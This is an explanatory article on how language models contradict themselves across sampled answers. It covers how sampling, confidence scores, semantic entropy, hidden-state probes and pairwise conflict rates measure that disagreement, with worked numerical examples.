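# Detecting contradictory answers from language models by measuring disagreement across sampled responses

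## What does it mean for a language model to contradict itself?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can answer the same question differently each time someone asks it. Most of the differences are harmless, such as a new wording or a different example, but sometimes the model produces a *contradiction*, which is a pair of answers to the same question that cannot both be true when read in the same sense.

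Contradictions can reveal a model's errors even when the user doesn't know the right answer. The user can ask the same question again, and if the answers conflict, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers apply this idea by sampling several answers and computing their *disagreement*, a measure of how much the answers differ in meaning. Sampling one answer and giving it a confidence score requires less computation. How these two signals are related, and which errors cannot be detected with either, are open questions.

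### Two accounts of HTTPS

The padlock in a browser's address bar shows that a site uses the HTTPS protocol. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents two answers from one model, Claude Opus 4.7, to the question of whether the padlock means that a site is safe. Both answers are no, since a phishing site can have a padlock too, but they differ on what HTTPS does guarantee. One lists exactly two guarantees: encryption of the data in transit, and proof that the site holds the domain name it claims. According to the other, HTTPS means "one specific thing", encryption, and "That's it." Neither answer contains a hedge, and both scored 9 or more out of 10 for quality.

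If HTTPS gives two guarantees, it does not give only one, so at least one of the answers is wrong. Read strictly, both are, because HTTPS also protects a page against tampering on the way and the list of two leaves that out. (The origin of the pair is slightly unclear. The study's main text presents it as two scored runs, while the appendix that prints the answers in full describes its examples as coming from outside the formal evaluation set.)

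The researchers drew their prompts from WildChat, a collection of 3.2 million conversations between real users and chatbots. They found 14,727 prompts about security or privacy and chose 270 in which the user wanted advice, 30 in each of nine categories. They ran each prompt ten times, independently, on each of five models. To assess quality, three of the models graded each answer against a checklist of what a correct answer should cover. The researchers averaged the three grades after noticing that GPT-5.5 and Gemini each gave their own answers the highest marks.

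Kim and colleagues measured consistency separately. The grading models first extracted the sentences in each answer that were relevant to the checklist. An *entailment model*, which judges whether one text implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another, then compared the sentences from every pair of runs in both directions, with ten runs giving 45 pairs. Kim and colleagues averaged the 45 scores, each between 0 and 1, and counted the answers to a prompt as consistent if the average exceeded 0.5.

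| Model | Prompts answered consistently, of 270 | Mean quality, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 263 (97.4%) | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 (97.0%) | 8.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 255 (94.4%) | 8.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 249 (92.2%) | 8.47 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 242 (89.6%) | 7.90 |

These rates do not count contradictions directly, and they could overstate or understate how common contradictions are. Averaging over 45 pairs can let a prompt pass as consistent even when many of its answers conflict. Suppose, to simplify, that every agreeing pair scores 1 and every conflicting pair scores 0. If three of the ten runs give the opposite answer to the other seven, 24 of the 45 pairs still agree, so the average is 0.53 and the prompt passes as consistent. With a fourth dissenting run, only 21 pairs agree, and the average falls below the threshold to 0.47.

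A low score does not always mean a contradiction, because one answer may include details that another leaves out. Two runs of Gemini 3.1 recommended the same default file permissions for Linux, but only one suggested stricter settings for private data. Kim and colleagues class this as a difference in specificity. They still consider it a risk, since a user who gets only the shorter answer may leave private files on the looser setting.

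Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the same kind of fault that users can encounter over time. Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity, spent ten weeks in 2026 asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. Its staff then annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. These ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Many of the answers were accurate and stayed so. Full Fact reports that answers were clearly inconsistent in "a handful of cases", including one model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

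A more common weakness was that chatbots presented outdated information as current. Policies and official figures can change within ten weeks, so an answer that differs from yesterday's contradicts it only if the fact has not changed.

### Why repeated runs differ

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything it has written so far, and turns the scores into probabilities. The software around the model picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one. This procedure is *sampling*. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance enters into it. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of picking that token is

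$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the model picks the most probable token more often. Raising the temperature to 2 changes them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so the model picks the other two more often. The ranking of the tokens stays the same. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1, and at a setting of zero, software usually picks the most probable token at each step.

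Most of these random choices don't affect the meaning of the answer, but a few determine it. Suppose a model answering the HTTPS question has written "HTTPS guarantees" and now gives probability 0.6 to "two" and 0.4 to "only" (the numbers are invented). The model computes all later probabilities with the sampled word in place, so after "two things" it will almost always list two things. Two runs from this point will then give conflicting answers with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

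The less likely branch can be much rarer than that. If it has probability 0.1, two runs differ only 18% of the time, so someone who asks twice will probably see no contradiction. With ten runs, the probability of seeing both versions rises to about 0.65. Studies of contradiction therefore use several *sampled answers*, which are drawn independently from the same model for the same question, with random word choice switched on.

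Runs can differ for reasons other than random token sampling. Even at temperature zero, a busy server may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding slightly and can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, so a random difference in the reasoning can change the conclusion. A chatbot with web search may find different pages each time, and if the runs are weeks apart, its maker may have replaced the underlying model.

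These other causes matter for both studies. Kim and colleagues left the models at their default settings to match what a typical user gets, so the three commercial models had reasoning and web search on. Some of the inconsistency they measured may therefore come from search results. This concern is stronger for a test that runs daily for ten weeks. To isolate the model's own uncertainty, an experiment has to keep the model and its entire input fixed, so that only the sampling varies.

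### Between runs, between questions, inside one answer

Full Fact defines a chatbot as consistent if the substance of its answer stays the same both from day to day and when the question is reworded. These two properties need different tests.

The main subject here is contradictions between runs of the same prompt. Using the same prompt has the advantage of ruling out changes in wording as the cause of a conflict, although the model may still interpret an ambiguous question differently in each run.

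A model can also contradict itself across different prompts. The simplest case is a reworded question that gets the opposite answer. The questions can also differ in content but be logically related. If a model answers yes to both "Is the Nile longer than the Amazon?" and "Is the Amazon longer than the Nile?", at least one answer must be wrong. Running either question many times would not expose this contradiction, since the model might answer yes every time. The tester needs to ask both questions and know how the answer to one constrains the answer to the other.

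Finally, a single answer can conflict with itself. The second HTTPS answer has a minor conflict of this kind: it first describes HTTPS as only encryption, then a few lines later lists protection against tampering. Encryption hides a message's contents, and detecting changes to the message is an additional guarantee, so the list does not fit the earlier "That's it". A careful reader can find such a conflict without running the model again. These conflicts are more likely to matter in longer answers, which contain more claims that could conflict.

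### What a contradiction proves

When two answers contradict each other, at least one is false. For a yes-or-no question with a definite answer, exactly one is false. Answers to an open question can all be wrong, like the two counts of what HTTPS guarantees.

With more than two answers, the same reasoning gives a lower bound on the number of errors. If we sort ten sampled answers into groups so that answers within a group agree and answers in different groups conflict, at most one group can be right. If the largest group holds six of the ten, at least four answers are wrong. In general, the share of wrong answers is at least one minus the share in the largest group. The bound does not identify which answers are wrong, and the largest group may well be among them. Semantic entropy, a widely used measure of disagreement, also starts by grouping answers by meaning.

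When all ten answers agree, the bound is zero and carries no information. The answers could all be correct, or they could be a *repeated error*, a wrong answer that the model gives in every sample. Agreement therefore doesn't establish accuracy. In the table above, Llama 4 Scout was the most consistent of the five models but had the lowest quality. Its average quality was at least 7, the start of the "good" range, on only 47% of prompts, compared with 98% for GPT-5.5.

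An answer may get a low grade on a checklist because of omissions as well as falsehoods, so the comparison does not measure truthfulness alone. But some of Llama 4's failures were clearly factual errors. For example, it wrote that Google Workspace can delete inactive accounts automatically, which Google's guide contradicts.

Agreement across samples still makes an answer more likely to be right if the model's wrong answers tend to change from sample to sample while its right answers stay the same. Experiments have to establish whether this holds, and the result may differ between models and between kinds of question.

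### Confidence scores for a single answer

A score that needs only one answer is appealing because drawing ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as drawing one. *Single-answer confidence* means any such score. Three kinds appear repeatedly in the research.

*Token confidence* is computed from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. This product shrinks as answers get longer, which would make any long answer look doubtful, so researchers often use an average per token instead. In this example, the geometric mean is about 0.71. Both measures require access to the token probabilities, which not every commercial provider offers.

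*Stated confidence* is what the model writes about its own certainty, either in words ("I'm fairly sure") or as a number when the prompt asks for one. It works with any chatbot because it only requires text output. The number is sampled like the rest of the text, so a second request may produce a different one.

*P(True)* is the probability that a model gives to the token "true" when a tester shows it the original question with its own answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. Token confidence depends partly on phrasing, since a correct fact in an unusual wording gets a low probability. P(True) measures correctness more directly, but it still relies on the model's assessment of its own answer.

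Researchers judge all these scores mainly by calibration and AUROC. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

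Suppose a model answers five questions. Its three correct answers have confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and its two wrong answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.3. Its average confidence of 0.62 nearly matches its accuracy of 0.60. A proper test needs far more answers and compares confidence with accuracy at each confidence level, since overconfidence in one range can cancel out underconfidence in another. AUROC here is the fraction of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher score. This is true of five of the six pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

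A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Dividing all five confidence scores by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.83, because the order is the same, but the model's average confidence is then about 6% while 60% of its answers are right. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 makes calibration perfect on these five questions but lowers the AUROC to 0.5, because the score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. A high AUROC is useful for choosing the most doubtful answers to check, while calibration matters when someone treats "70%" as a probability and acts on it. AUROC also works for scores that are not probabilities, so researchers can apply it to disagreement between sampled answers, counting low disagreement as a high score, and compare the result with the AUROC of a confidence score.

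## Why can the confidence score of one answer not reveal a contradiction?

A confidence score cannot reveal a contradiction because it describes only one answer, and a contradiction is a relation between two. The answer "1961" contradicts "1958" but not "in the early sixties", and the answer "1961" doesn't show which of these the model would have given on another run. To find how often a model contradicts itself on a question, one needs to know what else it might answer, how likely each answer is, and which answers conflict.

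In symbols, let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $C(y, y')$ be 1 if two answers contradict each other and 0 if they don't. The chance that two sampled answers conflict is

$$D(x) = \sum_{y}\sum_{y'} p(y \mid x)\, p(y' \mid x)\, C(y, y')$$

Token confidence uses only the probability of the answer the model wrote. It doesn't use the probabilities of the other answers or any of the values of $C$. Stated confidence and P(True) come from asking the model about its answer, so they might reflect how much its answers vary, but they aren't guaranteed to.

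The argument is narrow because a few confidence scores do put a limit on $D$ and the model computes much more than its written answer contains.

### Identical scores, different contradictions

Suppose a model writes "Work on the new railway bridge across the river finally began in early 1961". Counting each word as one token and ignoring the full stop, the answer has 14 tokens. The model gave 13 of them a probability of 0.98 and one a probability of 0.40, and at that token it had two alternatives with probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25. (All the numbers are invented.)

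In case A the uncertain token is the year, which could be 1958 or 1964. In case B the year has a high probability, and the uncertain token is the verb, which could be "began", "started" or "commenced". The other 13 tokens each have a probability of 98%, and we can assume that their alternatives change only the wording.

| | Case A: uncertain year | Case B: uncertain verb |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of token probabilities | 0.94 | 0.94 |
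| Geometric mean | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the whole text | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Chance that two fresh answers conflict | 65.5% | 0% |

In case A, two newly sampled answers agree only if they give the same year. The probability of that is 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345, so they conflict 65.5% of the time. In case B, every answer gives the same year, so two answers never conflict.

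Knowing the probability of each written word is not enough in general, although in this example a reader who knows which word got 0.40 could guess that a doubtful year is worse than a doubtful verb. A model that splits its probability between "four" and "five" can give "four" the same probability as a model that splits it between "four" and "4". If both write "four", the probability of that word doesn't show whether the alternative was a different number or the same number in another form.

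*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that if two situations give a score the same input but differ in the quantity it should measure, no formula applied to that input can recover the quantity. Changing the formula, for example from a mean to a minimum, therefore can't distinguish "five" from "4".

Detecting a contradiction requires comparing the meanings of the possible answers as well as knowing their probabilities. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with two models asked for the capital of France. The first answers "Paris", "Rome" or "London" with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the second answers "Paris", "It's Paris" or "London" with the same probabilities. Both distributions have an entropy, a measure of how spread out they are, of 0.94. Adding up the probabilities of answers with the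 same meaning before computing the entropy gives what the paper calls *semantic entropy*, which is still 0.94 for the first model but 0.33 for the second. Two answers sampled from the first model conflict 58% of the time, compared with 18% for the second.

### How averaging hides the deciding word

Averaging over tokens also dilutes the effect of the one token that matters. In case A, uncertainty about the year makes about two in three pairs of answers conflict, yet the geometric mean is 0.92, only 0.06 lower than if the year were as certain as the other words. In a 50-token answer with the same uncertainty about the year and the other 49 tokens at 0.98, the mean rises to 0.96, although the chance of a conflict is still 65.5%.

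The average can even rank a consistent answer below a contradictory one. Suppose a 14-token answer has 12 tokens with probability 0.98 and two with probability 0.60 that affect the wording but not the meaning. Its geometric mean is 0.91, slightly lower than in case A.

Researchers average over an answer's tokens to correct for length, but Kuhn and colleagues point out that this relies on the assumption that longer answers are no more uncertain than short ones. They consider this assumption roughly true for some tasks and false for others.

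Giving important words more weight reduces the dilution. *MARS* (2024) uses the example of the answer "Mars is known as the Red Planet" to a question about which planet has that name. Only "Mars" answers the question, but an ordinary average weights all the words equally. MARS instead weights each word according to how much it contributes to the meaning. TokenSAR, described in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), finds the weights by deleting one token at a time and measuring how much the meaning of the text changes.

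If such a method gave the year half of the total weight, the score in case A would fall from 0.92 to about 0.63, a much clearer warning. But the weights depend on the word the model wrote, not on what it might have written instead. The verb "began" also matters to the sentence, so case B's score could fall too, and "four" gets the same weight whether the alternative is "five" or the equivalent "4".

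Scoring an answer by its lowest token probability avoids dilution, but long answers contain many free choices of wording, so almost all of them will have at least one low-probability token.

### When a probability does limit contradiction

There is one kind of confidence from which the chance of a contradiction follows fairly closely: the total probability $p$ that the model gives to a *meaning*, added up over all the ways of wording it. Assume that answers with different meanings always conflict. Two sampled answers both have the meaning in question with probability $p^2$, so they conflict at most $1 - p^2$ of the time. They can also agree by sharing some other meaning. This is most likely when a single rival meaning takes all of the remaining probability, and then it happens $(1-p)^2$ of the time. The chance of a conflict therefore satisfies

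$$2p(1-p) \;\le\; D \;\le\; 1 - p^2$$

The two bounds differ by $(1-p)^2$, so they are close together when $p$ is high and far apart when it is low. At $p = 0.9$, two answers conflict between 18% and 19% of the time, which may be more than a reader expects when one answer has 90% confidence. At $p = 0.4$, the value for the year 1961 in case A, the range is 48% to 84%, which includes the true figure of 65.5%. If some of the different meanings are compatible, the upper bound still holds but the lower one may not.

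One answer is not enough to determine $p$. *CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda et al., 2025) describes this as a basic weakness of scores computed from a single text, because the model gives the probability of one wording, while the probability of a meaning is the sum over all the wordings that express it. The paper also shows that a model can assign very different probabilities to answers that mean the same thing, so the probability of one wording is a poor guide to the sum.

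The probability of one wording is still useful, because a meaning must be at least as probable as any single text that expresses it. If a model gives a short answer such as a name with probability 0.95, measured at the temperature used for sampling, two of its answers can conflict at most 9.75% of the time, so token confidence rules out frequent contradiction in this case. This limit quickly becomes weaker as answers get longer. Fourteen tokens with a probability of 0.98 each have a joint probability of 0.75, which only limits conflicts to 43%. For the railway bridge, the joint probability is 0.31 and the limit is about 91% in both cases, which is correct but nearly useless. An average per token gives no such limit.

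When a question has few possible answers, one can compute $p$ without sampling. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) describes a procedure that multiplies the token probabilities within each complete candidate phrase, then adds the results for phrases with the same meaning. Any remaining probability belongs to unlisted phrases and is left unassigned. If the listed ways of saying "1961" add up to 0.40 and 0.10 is left over, $p$ lies between 0.40 and 0.50. Open questions have too many possible phrasings to list them all.

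The bounds don't apply to the chance that an answer is *correct*, which stated confidence and P(True) are meant to estimate. Even a model whose confidence is perfectly calibrated may contradict itself often or never. Suppose two models both attach 90% confidence to every answer and are both right 90% of the time. The first always gives the right answer to nine questions in ten and always gives the same wrong answer to the tenth, so it never contradicts itself. The second answers every question correctly in 90% of samples, so two of its answers to the same question conflict 18% to 19% of the time.

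Two contradictory answers can't both be true, so their probabilities of being correct can't add up to more than 100%. If a model gave 90% to each of the two HTTPS answers described earlier, at least one score would be too high, but a tester would need both answers to notice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found that stated confidence also changes with the format of the request.

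### Scores that use the rejected alternatives

The software that runs a model has access to the probabilities of the words it didn't pick, and a score can use them without generating a second answer. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, do this with a score called Claim Conditioned Probability. At each word, their method takes the most probable alternatives and puts each one in place of the written word. An entailment model then compares the changed text with the original, up to that word. If $E$ is the total probability of the alternatives that entail the original (including the written word itself) and $K$ is the total for those that contradict it, the score of the word is

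$$\text{CCP} = \frac{E}{E + K}$$

Neutral alternatives are excluded. For example, a model could have named the subject a person studied instead of the year they graduated, which is a different claim but not a conflicting one.

This score distinguishes the two railway bridge cases. In case A, 1958 and 1964 both contradict 1961, so the year's score is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35 + 0.25) = 0.40. In case B, assuming the entailment model recognises the synonyms, the probabilities of the three verbs add up to 1, so the score is 1. Fadeeva and colleagues multiply the scores of all the words in a claim and subtract the product from 1, which gives an uncertainty of 0.60 for case A and 0 for case B.

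In tests on biographies written by seven models in four languages, the method found false claims better than simpler token scores did. In a biography of the singer Madonna, it highlighted a wrong number of Grammy awards, whereas a score based on word probability highlighted a true claim.

The method compares unfinished sentences, so it can miss a contradiction that only appears once they are complete. In the invented HTTPS example, the candidate continuations were "HTTPS guarantees two" and "HTTPS guarantees only". Neither fragment makes a complete claim, and an entailment model could well label them neutral. Exposing the conflict requires finishing both sentences, and finishing the second means drawing another answer. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) also compares candidate tokens for contradictions, to score the separate claims in an answer.

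For short factual answers, an even simpler score contains much of the same information. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 questions from each of two factual question sets. They had each model write one answer, always picking the most probable token. They then skipped openings such as "Answer:" to find the first token with real content, and computed the entropy over the 100 most probable candidates in that position. Low entropy means high confidence. They compared this score with agreement among ten sampled answers, measured with an entailment model.

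The correlation between first-token confidence and agreement ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, so a straight-line fit on first-token confidence would explain between 29% and 58% of the variation in agreement. First-token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as agreement did, with a mean AUROC of 0.820 against 0.793, although its advantage was statistically significant for only three of the six pairs of model and question set.

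The likely reason is that the first content word of a short answer is often the answer, or at least the start of the name. If the model is uncertain there, it is usually uncertain between different answers. The score does not use meaning, so if the uncertain token in the railway bridge example came first, its confidence would be about 0.77 in both cases. Gabriel and Wang limit their conclusion to short answers in English and warn that it may not hold for longer texts or larger models.

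### Predicting disagreement before the model answers

Disagreement is a relation between answers, but the *rate* of disagreement is a property of the model and the question, so it is possible to predict the rate without scoring any answer. The natural place to look is the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes for each token, layer by layer, on the way to the next word. Liang and colleagues point out that the hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token. These probabilities, extended over whole answers and grouped by meaning, determine how often the model disagrees with itself. A classifier that reads the hidden states could therefore find part of this information early.

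Kossen, Han and colleagues trained such classifiers in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024). A *probe* is a small model, here a logistic regression, that makes a prediction from the hidden state. For each training question, they saved the hidden state from one ordinary answer, then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed the semantic entropy of those ten. They split the entropies into "high" and "low" at the threshold that kept the values in each group closest to the group's mean, and trained the probe to predict the group. Training requires the ten samples for each question but doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Once trained, the probe needs only one pass of the model.

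The probes predicted fairly well whether semantic entropy was high in models of the time. For short answers from Llama 2 (7B and 70B), Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, their AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They did almost as well using the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They also worked for full-sentence answers from Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B.

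A probe might succeed by detecting the type of question rather than the model's uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues found a likely example in a set of biomedical questions, many of them yes-or-no. Such questions tend to have low entropy because they have only two possible answers, so a probe can score well just by identifying them.

As a check, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy dropped from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated chance of high entropy also dropped, from a cluster around 0.9, even though its training data included no questions with such passages. This is good evidence that the probe responds to more than the type of question, but it doesn't show how much more.

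Kossen and colleagues also used the probes to detect wrong answers. On question sets that were not in the training data, the probes beat those trained directly on correctness by 2 to 11 AUROC points (on a 100-point scale). They did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on newer models (Ministral 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B) and found a similar gap. The table gives the mean AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

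| Questions | Semantic entropy, ten samples | Semantic entropy probe | Mean token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.646 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.662 |
| MedicalQA (medical exams) | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.622 |

On average, the probe recovered part of sampling's advantage on the first two sets and none on the third, but results varied widely between models. On TriviaQA, the probe nearly matched sampling for Gemma (0.748 against 0.752) but fell far behind for Llama (0.723 against 0.884). Each model's test set had only about 150 questions, so differences of a few points for a single model mean little.

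Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap in a larger test, reported in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*. They trained a probe on 4,000 questions and tested it on 1,000, using models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from five families. On TriviaQA, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.759, against 0.804 for semantic entropy from 32 samples. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the probe reached 0.628 and semantic entropy 0.663.

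That study's main proposal goes further than a probe by training a small network to predict, from the hidden state at the end of the question, a distribution over meanings, represented as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. The network's score is based on the *collision probability*. For a list of separate meanings, this is the chance that two draws have the same meaning, which equals $1 - D$ if different meanings always conflict. On TriviaQA, the network's AUROC was 0.708, about the same as the 0.699 from measuring the spread of actual samples in the same space, but well below that of semantic entropy. One possible reason for the gap is that very similar texts, such as "1961" and "1958", can contradict each other.

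All of these comparisons measure how well a score detects errors. Ghosh and colleagues instead tested how well disagreement can be predicted, using five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their probes used the hidden state at the last token of the question to predict whether the semantic entropy of ten samples would be above or below the median. They added a control that the earlier work lacked, a classifier that uses only which words occur in the question, without running the language model.

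The control predicted disagreement on factual questions surprisingly well, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.89 depending on the model and question set. In 9 of 11 combinations of model and question set, it did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe became useful. The probes did better in later layers, beating the control by 0.04 to 0.13 at their best layer. That lead is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best of 21 depths on the same questions and kept only combinations in which the probe won at some depth.

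The hidden states seem to contain information about disagreement that isn't in the words of the question, but part of a probe's success comes from detecting which questions are hard. A probe can indicate that answers to a question about an obscure novelist are likely to vary, but it can't supply a second answer, so the user still doesn't know whether the doubtful part is the novelist's birthplace, the date or the title of the book.

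## How is disagreement between sampled answers measured?

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) divides measuring disagreement into three steps: sample several answers to one question, compare their meanings in pairs, and turn the comparisons into a single number. Researchers have proposed many methods for the second and third steps, and these methods can give quite different results for the same answers.

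Suppose we sample ten answers from the model in case A about when work on the railway bridge began, and get 1961 five times, 1958 three times and 1964 twice. We use this example throughout.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Most methods use an entailment model to determine which answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. They attach the question to each answer before checking, because "1961" alone is not a statement and can't entail anything. "Work began in 1961" and "The work started in 1961" go in the same group. "Work began in early 1961" entails "Work began in 1961", but not the reverse, so these two answers go in different groups.

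The grouping algorithm takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. An answer joins the first group it matches, or starts a new group if it matches none. If the ten answers are sorted by year from 1961 to 1964, this takes 14 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair takes 45.

The shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Lin and colleagues point out that an entailment model's judgments may not have this property, in which case the groups can depend on the order of the answers.

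Two-way entailment is a strict test. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) relaxes it for short answers about people's lives, treating two answers as equivalent if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This puts "1961" and "early 1961" in the same group. But if "1961" were the group's first member, "late 1961" would also join, even though it contradicts "early 1961".

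Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) note in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* that for multiple-choice questions, grouping answers by meaning reduces to grouping them by the chosen letter. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) covers English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. It replaces the entailment model with LaBSE, which turns text in many languages into lists of numbers, and groups answers whose lists have a cosine similarity above 0.75. This risks grouping different answers such as "1961" and "1958" together.

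### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy summarises the groups by how evenly the model's probability is spread over them. If $c$ is a meaning and $s$ a text that expresses it, the formula is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Two practical versions estimate $p(c \mid x)$ from the sample. The *probability-weighted* version adds up the probabilities of the sampled texts in each group and divides by the total for all groups. The *counting* version, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, needs only the text of the answers. It estimates $p(c \mid x)$ as $n_c/M$, where $n_c$ is the number of answers in group $c$ and $M$ is the total number of answers.

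For the railway bridge, the counting version gives

$$-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) = 1.03 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The score would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or 2.30, if they all had different meanings. A score of 1.03 nats means the answers are about as spread out as they would be across 2.8 equally likely meanings, since $e^{1.03}$ is 2.8.

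Suppose the model answers with only the year, so that each meaning has one wording, and the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The weighted version counts each distinct text once and takes the proportions from the model's probabilities, so it gives the exact entropy, 1.08. The counting version gives 1.03 because 1961 happened to come up more often than expected. The weighted version's advantage shrinks when answers are full sentences, because ten samples then cover only a small part of the ways to express each meaning. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

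Kuhn and colleagues originally used a slightly different formula, which averages $-\ln p(c \mid x)$ over the groups found. If each group enters once, a rare meaning has as much weight as a common one. For three meanings with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, this average is 2.37, while the entropy is 0.36. Published values of semantic entropy are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula.

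### Counting conflicts

Entropy depends on how many different meanings the answers have, even if those meanings are compatible. If two of the five 1961 answers said "early 1961" instead, two-way entailment would produce four groups, of three, two, three and two answers. The entropy would rise from 1.03 to 1.37, although the answers would not conflict any more than before.

In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, Llama 2 Chat 70B was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. These answers can all be true, but the entailment test put them in two groups, so semantic entropy wrongly marked the answer as unreliable. The counting formula gives 0.64 for these three answers.

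To count contradictions, one has to test for them directly. With $C$ again 1 for a contradictory pair and 0 otherwise, the *pairwise conflict rate* of $M$ answers is

$$\hat{D} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} C(y_i, y_j)$$

The ten railway bridge answers form 45 pairs. Ten pairs agree on 1961, three on 1958 and one on 1964, which leaves 31 conflicts, a rate of 0.69. Changing "1961" to "early 1961" in two answers does not change the rate. The rate for the three BSkyB answers is 0. The rate is an unbiased estimate of $D$, the chance that two fresh answers conflict, which is 65.5% in case A. Some methods score each pair with the entailment model's probability of a contradiction instead of 0 or 1.

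A contradiction test can miss uncertainty when bad answers have too little in common to conflict. Lin and colleagues show ten answers to the question of why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, including "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds", "Soldiers returning from battle" and "because they were". Few of these contradict each other, so a score based on contradiction indicated low uncertainty, while a score based on entailment correctly indicated high uncertainty.

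This may explain why entailment predicted errors better than contradiction did in their experiments. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes LUQ, a measure that also averages the strength of entailment between pairs. Such scores measure a lack of agreement, which helps find unreliable answers but overstates how often a model contradicts itself.

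Even a correct contradiction test assumes that all the answers address the same reading of the question, which is not always true when the question is ambiguous.

### Scoring one answer against the others

Semantic entropy and the pairwise conflict rate each give one score for the whole set of ten answers, but a user who has received one of those answers may want a score for it alone. The simplest choice is the share of the other answers that conflict with it. A 1961 answer conflicts with 5 of the 9 others (0.56), a 1958 answer with 7 (0.78), and a 1964 answer with 8 (0.89). The average of these scores over the ten answers equals the pairwise conflict rate, 0.69.

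Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied this idea to passages. Their method takes a main answer, draws $N$ more, and scores each sentence of the main answer by how strongly the samples contradict it. The entailment model gives a raw score $z_e$ for entailment and $z_c$ for contradiction, and the score of sentence $i$ is

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\exp(z_c^{(n)})}{\exp(z_e^{(n)}) + \exp(z_c^{(n)})}$$

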